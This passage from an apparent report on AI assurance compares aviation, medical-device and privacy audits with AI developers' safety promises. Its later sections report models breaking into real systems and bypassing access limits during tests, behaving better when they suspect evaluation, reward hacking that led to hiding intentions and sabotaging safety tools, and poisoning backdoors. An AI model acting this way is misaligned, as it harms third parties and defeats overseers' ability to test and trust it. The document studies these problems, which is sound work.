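American airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time the sensors show a problem. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do the delegated work, and supervisors who interfere with them can face penalties. Manufacturers must also give the FAA more information about critical systems, including those that can move an aircraft's controls without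 a pilot's command.

These changes mainly concerned design, but Boeing also had problems in its factories. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. After the crashes, the FAA had stopped Boeing's staff from issuing the final certificate for each finished MAX. In September 2025 it returned some of this work to them, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff taking alternate weeks. If FAA inspectors regularly find more defects than Boeing's staff do in similar aircraft, the agency will know that it has delegated too much.

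### Breast implants

A company could sell breast implants in the European Union with a certificate from a private certifier of its choice, without a government's approval. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland in 1997 and chose a procedure in which the certifier mainly assessed PIP's quality system and also reviewed documents about the design. Surgeons and patients had to trust that the implants contained the silicone those documents described.

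TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested.

PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use, and its staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French health inspectors exposed the fraud in March 2010, after doctors reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

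Business records can expose this kind of fraud. Suppose a company makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each (these figures are invented), so it needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show that it bought only ten tonnes of approved gel, it must have filled most of the implants with something else. The company could forge the invoices, but an auditor could ask the supplier for its own copies.

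The courts had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland should have made such checks. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier for €40,000, and Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what European law required. In February 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also said that certifiers' work was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation to national law. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

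This rule is defensible because most manufacturers do not commit fraud, and a certifier that treated every client as a suspect would charge all of them more. But a certifier that checks very little is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate further.

French courts eventually held TÜV Rheinland liable for work over which it had owed no damages in another country. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the company in 2015, but France's highest court overturned that judgment in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the certifier had been negligent and had to compensate many of the women who had sued.

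In 2017 the EU adopted a regulation on medical devices that required certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. A company that wanted to repeat PIP's fraud could no longer rely on having time to clear the factory before an inspection.

### Online privacy

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then allowing others to see it. Facebook settled, and the settlement became a binding order the next year. The order required Facebook to set up a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years, without specifying exactly how the company should protect its users. The FTC and the public then had to trust that a programme that passed its assessments would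 keep people's data safe.

Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to assess the privacy controls that Facebook said it had in place. In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that the controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that Facebook was protecting users' privacy. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a former lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued that people mistook such reports for audits, when the assessors could base their conclusions largely on what the company's managers asserted.

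In March 2018 newspapers revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. About 270,000 people had installed a researcher's personality quiz app. Facebook at that time also let apps collect data about users' friends, so the researcher may have reached as many as 87 million people. By December 2015, less than halfway through the period for which PwC approved Facebook's controls, the company had learned that the researcher had passed data to Cambridge Analytica.

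The researcher broke Facebook's rules by passing on the data, but the rules had allowed the app to collect it. An assessor who checked only whether Facebook followed its own programme could therefore have missed much of the problem. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had also enforced its rules inconsistently, sometimes taking into account how much money it made from an app's developer.

In July 2019 the FTC announced a penalty of $5 billion, about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year, and a stricter order. Assessors now had to gather their own evidence, take samples and run tests, and could not rely mainly on statements from management. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify personally that the company was complying. In 2023 the FTC said that the new independent assessor had found many gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The programme had changed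 since PwC's reports, so the findings are not directly comparable, but they suggest that an assessor with stricter instructions finds more.

### Deception, weak checks and inadequate rules

The three scandals involved different kinds of failure, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | Clearest example | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The producer deceives the people checking it | PIP hid its industrial silicone | Unannounced visits, product tests and suppliers' records |
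| The check is too shallow, or the checker is too close to the producer | PwC approved Facebook's controls; Boeing's delegated staff worked under pressure from Boeing | Assessors who gather their own evidence and do not depend on the producer |
| People follow the process, but it does not ensure a sound product | The FAA certified an aircraft with a dangerous flaw in MCAS | Better rules and more realistic tests of the finished product |

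Most real cases involve more than one of these three failures. PIP lied, but TÜV Rheinland's audits were also too shallow to catch it, and PIP paid for them, just as Enron and factories in Gujarat paid their own auditors. The MAX arguably involved all three. The FDA's pilot harmed nobody because the agency kept its normal reviews while it tested the alternative, so it learned that a good company does not guarantee a good product before any patient depended on the alternative.

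In one respect, an AI developer could deceive an auditor more easily than PIP did. PIP had to hide barrels of silicone, whereas a developer can replace the model behind an online service in seconds. However, an auditor can calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's files, which changes if anyone alters even one number. If the developer lets the auditor inspect its servers, the auditor can use the fingerprint to check that customers are using the model it tested. Breast implants had no such fingerprint, but a laboratory could identify the wrong silicone much more easily than an auditor can identify a dangerous model by examining its files.

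Facebook's case is the closest parallel to AI. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, much as Facebook designed its own privacy programme, so an audit against the framework alone can likewise miss flaws in the framework itself. Facebook, now called Meta, is also one of the six companies due to hire outside auditors under the White House accord. The FTC's 2019 order would be a better model for those contracts than its first order because it specifies how assessors must obtain their evidence. Both FTC orders were binding, however, and the accord is not.

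Like Boeing, AI developers know much more about their product than any regulator does, and they face pressure from competitors. An outside auditor who hopes for a job at the developer may be no more independent than Boeing's delegated employees. Brundage and colleagues therefore want people to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. They also propose standard terms for audits, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. The FAA can keep an aircraft on the ground until it is satisfied, but a developer can release a general AI model in the United States without any comparable certificate. A regulator that delegates work to a developer but cannot refuse a release would be in a weaker position than the FAA was with Boeing.

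Boeing's failures do not show that delegation is always a mistake. American regulators have relied on private experts, including manufacturers' employees, for most of the history of commercial aviation, and the inspector general describes the FAA's safety record as historically excellent. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes, the rate was one death for every 13.7 million boardings.

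Delegation does not fully explain why flying became safer, because engines, navigation and pilot training also improved. Regulators also had strong evidence about the product itself. An aircraft type flies for decades with few major changes, so they can learn a great deal about each design. Crashes are obvious, and investigators can recover the flight recorders, find the cause and recommend changes to every similar aircraft. AI models change much faster, and their mistakes are often harder to notice.

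## How far AI developers have kept to their own rules

AI developers have a much shorter record than aircraft makers, but the largest have published safety promises since 2023, so outsiders can compare those promises with what they did. By the end of 2024, companies had documented about half of what they had promised the White House. Four leading developers have since weakened the promise that was most expensive to keep, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe. In some cases, though, a developer has given up business to keep to its rules.

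### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question where they found enough evidence that it had kept its commitment.

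The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, had the six highest scores.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. Wang and colleagues asked three questions about this for each of the 16 companies. The average score was 17%, or about eight positive answers out of 48, and 11 companies had none.

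A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and a company may guard its model weights well without saying how, because a description could help thieves. Some low scorers also mostly build on other companies' models, so they have few weights of their own to protect. Conversely, a company can earn a point by describing a programme that it barely runs. Claims that name an outside party are easier to confirm, because a sceptic can ask that party. Anthropic, for example, lists outside bodies that have tested its models, including the UK AI Security Institute.

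The researchers also had to interpret vague wording. For example, companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and other scorers might reasonably judge that by a different standard. The researchers could not tell whether the commitments had changed anything, because a company may get a point for work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the design of the scheme, which included no way to monitor what companies did. They recommend precise commitments suited to each kind of company, and a public progress report after, say, six months.

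### What the safety grades measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, using public material and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

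| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

For the White House scores, Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had done what they promised, while the institute's panel judged whether what companies do is good enough. A company could therefore keep a weak promise fully and still get a failing grade, or weaken a strong promise and still rank ahead of the others, as Anthropic did. The grades are even less informative about a particular product, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers not to treat them as proof of how safely a model performs in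 use.

The panel's comments on safety frameworks are more useful than the letters. The reviewers found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not establish which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Without such a procedure, nobody in the invented release decision described earlier would have to act on the finding that the model broke into eight of 20 networks.

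One indicator covers promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers, including Z.ai (then called Zhipu), promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The institute found that Z.ai still had not published one more than a year after the deadline. This is an unusually clear broken promise, because anyone can check whether a framework has been published.

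Most of the index requires more judgement. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far they disagreed. A company that keeps good safety work secret will score badly. Google DeepMind made this complaint about an earlier edition in 2025, telling the Guardian that the index did not take all of its safety efforts into account. A company can also lose credit simply by disagreeing with the institute, because one indicator gives credit for answering the institute's survey and another for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

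### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. For example, Anthropic would have to stop if an upcoming model might guide a novice through making a biological weapon and the company could not yet protect that model from theft.

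On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of the policy as based on more than two years' experience of what had worked and what had not. An executive was blunter, telling *TIME*, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, the company argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards.

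This argument is serious because if the most careful developer stops, it will lose customers to less careful ones, along with money and influence it could have used to improve safety. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and then none of them stops. Competition was also easy to foresee in 2023. A promise to pause is mainly useful when pausing is expensive, so a company that drops the promise because of competition removes it just when customers would most need it.

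In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that the new policy doesn't require anything to happen before a release. On his reading, Anthropic now commits to holding back only if it is ahead of its competitors. In a companion essay, he reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some have concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything.

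In exchange for the old promise, outsiders got more information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, rules on what the company may redact, and external review. METR's reviews of the risk reports later that year found errors and omissions that Anthropic might otherwise never have acknowledged. Reviewers can check a risk report as soon as it appears, but nobody could have tested the old promise before a crisis. The change would look better if Anthropic had added the reports without dropping the promise.

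An audit could miss a change of this kind, because a developer that changes a rule in time to avoid breaking it has a clean record. Even California's SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic issued three further revisions by 26 May. A hospital that had studied the policy in January would have had to read four new versions by the end of May to know what the company still promised.

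### "Not a safe AI company"

The dispute became much more public in November 2026. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, even as it warns that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Anthropic first sold shares to the public the day after the launch, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

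In its announcement, the center accused Anthropic of describing self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included Nobel laureates and AI safety researchers, but also people who want AI built as fast as possible and are unlikely to object to a company dropping a promise to pause.

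In Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a spokesperson answered the company's critics by saying that Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top" and remained true to that vision. The aim was to show that a company could build AI carefully, succeed commercially and make rivals compete on safety. This defends the company's strategy but not the decision to drop the commitment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been more specific in October. According to Constantin (2026), *I take responsibility*, he pointed to decisions that had lost the company business, such as holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control.

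The signatories do not show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, which the statement's introduction describes as part of the same race. They single out Anthropic because it presents itself as different. The chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute both signed, as did David Krueger, one of the seven experts behind the index that had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. Signing the statement is compatible with that ranking, because the best grade was a C+. A hospital choosing among the nine developers can use the ranking, but the grade matters more if it is deciding whether to rely on any of them without further checks.

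### Changes and late reports elsewhere

The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. They wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

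In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would confirm that the danger had changed before making any adjustment, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These are sensible limits, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

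Developers have also released models without the safety reports that usually accompany them. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public but published its safety documentation about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no separate safety report, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

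Either explanation may be reasonable, since a minor update does not need 100 pages of analysis, but both depend on a word that the company defined for itself. Customers can use an "experimental" model for real work, and a model that is not the company's best can still give dangerous advice. SB 53 has since removed some of this freedom. It requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and it defines such models mainly by the computing power used to train them.

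Developers have also loosened their rules on military use. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications at some point, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships. Anyone who relied on the original bans to predict the companies' conduct would have been wrong.

### Restraint that cost something

The best-known counterexample is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before criminals had a similar model. The institute reports that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in virtually every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting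 the model, although the restriction also advertised how capable it was.

People without authorisation soon used an unsophisticated method to gain access to the model Anthropic had restricted. An expert quoted by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, called this a humiliation for the company. The decision to restrict the model is evidence of good intentions, but customers also need to know whether Anthropic can carry out such decisions.

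In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the general public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Those suspensions reflect the government's caution and should not count as restraint by either company.

In July 2025, OpenAI voluntarily delayed the release of a model whose weights it planned to publish. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time for safety tests because nobody can recall weights once they are public. OpenAI released the model in early August. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to safety, especially as the company had already postponed the model in June for other reasons. Still, a developer that ignored safety would have had little reason to announce a delay and invite questions about what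 it was testing.

Developers have also sometimes treated a model as having met one of their thresholds when they could have argued otherwise. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with an agent that might have helped someone make biological weapons. These decisions show that the frameworks can affect what a company does. But in both cases the company had the safeguards ready and launched the product, so it gave up much less than it would have by pausing.

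A developer can keep to its own rules, even when that loses it business, and still be unable to say what its model did. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When interviewers later asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a deadly military strike, he said he did not know how the system had been used. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, since a person had made the final decision.

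### What a good record can predict

A record of kept promises is most useful when the next decision resembles the earlier ones, but the developer of a general model may next face a decision that involves much more money. Suppose a hospital thinks a developer is equally likely to be a principled company, which keeps every promise, or a calculating one, which keeps only those that cost less than $1 billion. If the developer then keeps ten promises that cost $10 million each, the hospital should still consider the two equally likely, because either kind of company would have kept them. If the developer keeps a promise that costs $2 billion, the hospital can rule out the calculating company.

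Real companies do not fit these categories exactly, and ten kept promises do at least make it less likely that a developer is careless or disorganised. But no leading developer has yet unilaterally stopped work on its best model for a long time while its competitors continued. At Anthropic's opening valuation, a pause that reduced the company's value by a tenth would have cost its shareholders $150 billion, far more than any of the restraint described above cost.

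In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute points out that these offers would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company committed to going first, so none can break its promise until the others have agreed to it, and none of the proposals defined what would trigger or end a pause.

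Competition may make it harder for developers to keep even their less demanding promises. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. This is one former employee's opinion, but Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason for changing its policy in February.

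The people who made a promise may also leave or lose control. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. A customer who trusted OpenAI in 2020 because of them would have found them running a competitor a year later. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

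Anthropic has also grown from a small group of researchers to more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. It now has public shareholders too, and critics quoted in McQue (2026), *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, expect this to test its commitment to put safety ahead of profit. To allow for such changes, a hospital can find the most expensive promise a developer has kept under its present owners and leaders, and treat any more expensive promise as untested.

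## Serious flaws in systems made by careful developers

Suppose the developer of the hospital's model has kept even its most expensive promises, its staff are competent and honest, and thorough auditors have found nothing to criticise. The model may still have a serious flaw. The developer's staff may not have thought to test for it, or may have tested under conditions unlike those on a ward. The model may have detected the test and behaved better than usual. Training may have gone wrong without anyone noticing, or someone may have changed the system after the auditors approved it.

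### A flaw that nobody tested for

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before the launch.

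| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed sets of questions | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
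| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some experts thought it "felt" slightly off |

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Managers launched the model on the strength of good test results, despite the unease of a few experts. OpenAI calls this the wrong decision.

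An auditor who checked the launch against the company's procedure would probably have found every step complete. The auditor could have noticed that one rule for the model's behaviour had no test by comparing the rules with the list of tests, but only because someone had already written that rule.

The user trial was also a poor check on this flaw. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training, and it believes this helped make the model too agreeable. The trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. People often like answers that flatter them, so these ratings could favour flattery in both the training and the trial.

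A medical model could have a similar flaw. If a tired doctor types in a diagnosis and asks for a second opinion, the model may simply agree. Examination questions would not reveal this, because they do not include a doctor's first guess.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the evidence is hard to quantify. These changes should help with the flaw it found, but the company accepts that its evaluations will not catch everything.

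### Tests that differ from real use

A developer can choose the right test and still run it under the wrong conditions. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report from the US National Research Council, gives an example from hospitals. An emergency unit may connect a dozen devices to one patient. Each manufacturer designs its device separately, but the devices affect one another through the patient's body. Every device could therefore pass its own test while the combination harms the patient. A hospital that connects a diagnostic model to its prescribing software likewise creates a system that the model's developer may never have tested.

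Anthropic made a different mistake in 2026, while running cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The company told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and its staff believed this was true. But a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet, and Claude broke into real computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner.

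When Anthropic's researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. A belief that the targets were imaginary therefore may not excuse its behaviour. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, also had an incident with the same model in July. It had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where,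 when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases in October. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude told a police department that it might have information about a homicide.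 Anthropic found that the cases had minimal effects and considered them much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects website owners but makes the evaluations less like real use. Testers can build a copy of a police form or a payment page, but they have to think of doing so first, and a model may be able to tell that the page is a copy.

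### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer's model may behave better in tests than in use.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be undergoing an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model that considers this possibility may not behave differently. But suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of the questions it takes to be real, and to none when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.08%, 25 times too low. They would have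 a 45% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 questions.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. Its researchers examined the model's internal activity during simulated audits and had another model judge whether this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The second model judged that it had in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader cannot correct the test results for the model's awareness.

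A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. The task offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, and Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers only one artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative.

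Testers can sometimes find speculation about being tested in a model's written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, notes that this has happened with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness, so the absence of such speculation will become less reassuring. Even an honest developer may then report, in good faith, a result that would not hold outside the test.

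### Training that goes wrong unnoticed

Training can also give a model habits that nobody intended. In an Anthropic experiment published in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming exercises, then trained it on real exercises where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, none of which the researchers had taught it.

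Ordinary safety training then fixed the model's behaviour in conversations but not in longer tasks it carried out as an agent. A developer that tested only conversations would have thought the problem solved. The researchers knew what to look for because they had created the conditions for cheating, but a developer whose exercises contain an accidental loophole would not.

Outsiders can plant a flaw as well. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added about 250 malicious documents to the training data of models of various sizes. Even the largest, with 13 billion parameters, then produced gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Testers who never typed the phrase would find nothing wrong. The experiment does not show that criminals could do the same to the hospital's model, because gibberish is easy to notice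 once it appears and the biggest commercial models are far larger.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a contest to test whether skilled auditors could find such a flaw if they suspected one. The researchers trained a model to exploit the mistakes of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. For example, the model had learned from its training text that reward models overrate recipes containing chocolate, so it put chocolate where it did not belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

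Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective. Three of them could examine the model's internal numbers and search its training data, and all three found the objective, one in 90 minutes. The fourth team could only ask the model questions, as a customer can, and did not find the objective.

The contest is good evidence that deep access helps auditors, and the hospital could reasonably ask whether its own auditors had it. It is weaker evidence that auditors would find a naturally occurring flaw. The teams had reason to expect that something was hidden, and the training data contained documents describing the mistakes the model had learned to exploit. There might be no such documents for a flaw that arose by accident in training.

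### Changes after approval

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Tully and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Network Open*) found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could examine.

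CrowdStrike explained the cause in a report that August. Months earlier, it had tested and released a new component that was designed for 21 inputs, but the surrounding code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because all the earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st input. The July update was the first to require a particular value there, so the program tried to read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the update because the checker was also written for 21 inputs.

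CrowdStrike was not obviously careless by the usual standards. It had a SOC 2 report on its data protection and an authorisation under FedRAMP, the programme through which American agencies approve the security of cloud services. Neither guaranteed that an update would not crash a computer. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its program, but it treated updates like the one in July as data and sent them to everyone at once.

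AI developers make the same distinction between large and small changes. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year by the time it withdrew the sycophantic April version. It had expected that update to be subtle, so it did not announce it prominently and published too little about what had changed. A business that had carefully tested the previous version would have had little warning that it needed to test again.

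A system can become unsafe when people use it differently, even if nobody changes the model. The National Research Council describes how pilots may come to depend on a moving map that its designers did not consider critical to the flight. A hospital might buy a model to offer second opinions, then find two years later that busy doctors have stopped forming their own opinions first. The developer's tests would still be accurate for second opinions, but the hospital would no longer be using the model that way.

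### What evidence about the developer adds to a test

Auditing the developer more thoroughly would not have removed most of these flaws. The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software in 2007. It found that a better process can lead to better software, but that the connection is too weak to be evidence that a particular program is dependable, and that "even an organization with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software".

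The committee wanted developers to state exactly which properties their software has and under what conditions, then support each claim with tests and analysis. It still saw a supporting role for evidence about the process, which can show, for example, that the software in use is the software that was tested.

Process evidence can also show that the developer reported all its results. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 5% of questions. It has about an 8% chance of completing a 50-question test without giving one. But if the developer runs 20 such tests with different questions, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 80%. A hospital that sees only the perfect score will be badly misled. An auditor can make that score far more informative, without testing the model, by confirming that the developer ran only one test or by seeing the results of all 20.

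Anthropic's break-ins provide a real example of this kind of check. The company first had AI agents search about 141,000 test records for incidents, and it found three. In August, while assembling records for an outside review by the evaluator METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

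A developer's response to a failure is also informative. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. A hospital can see this as a sign that the company takes incidents seriously.

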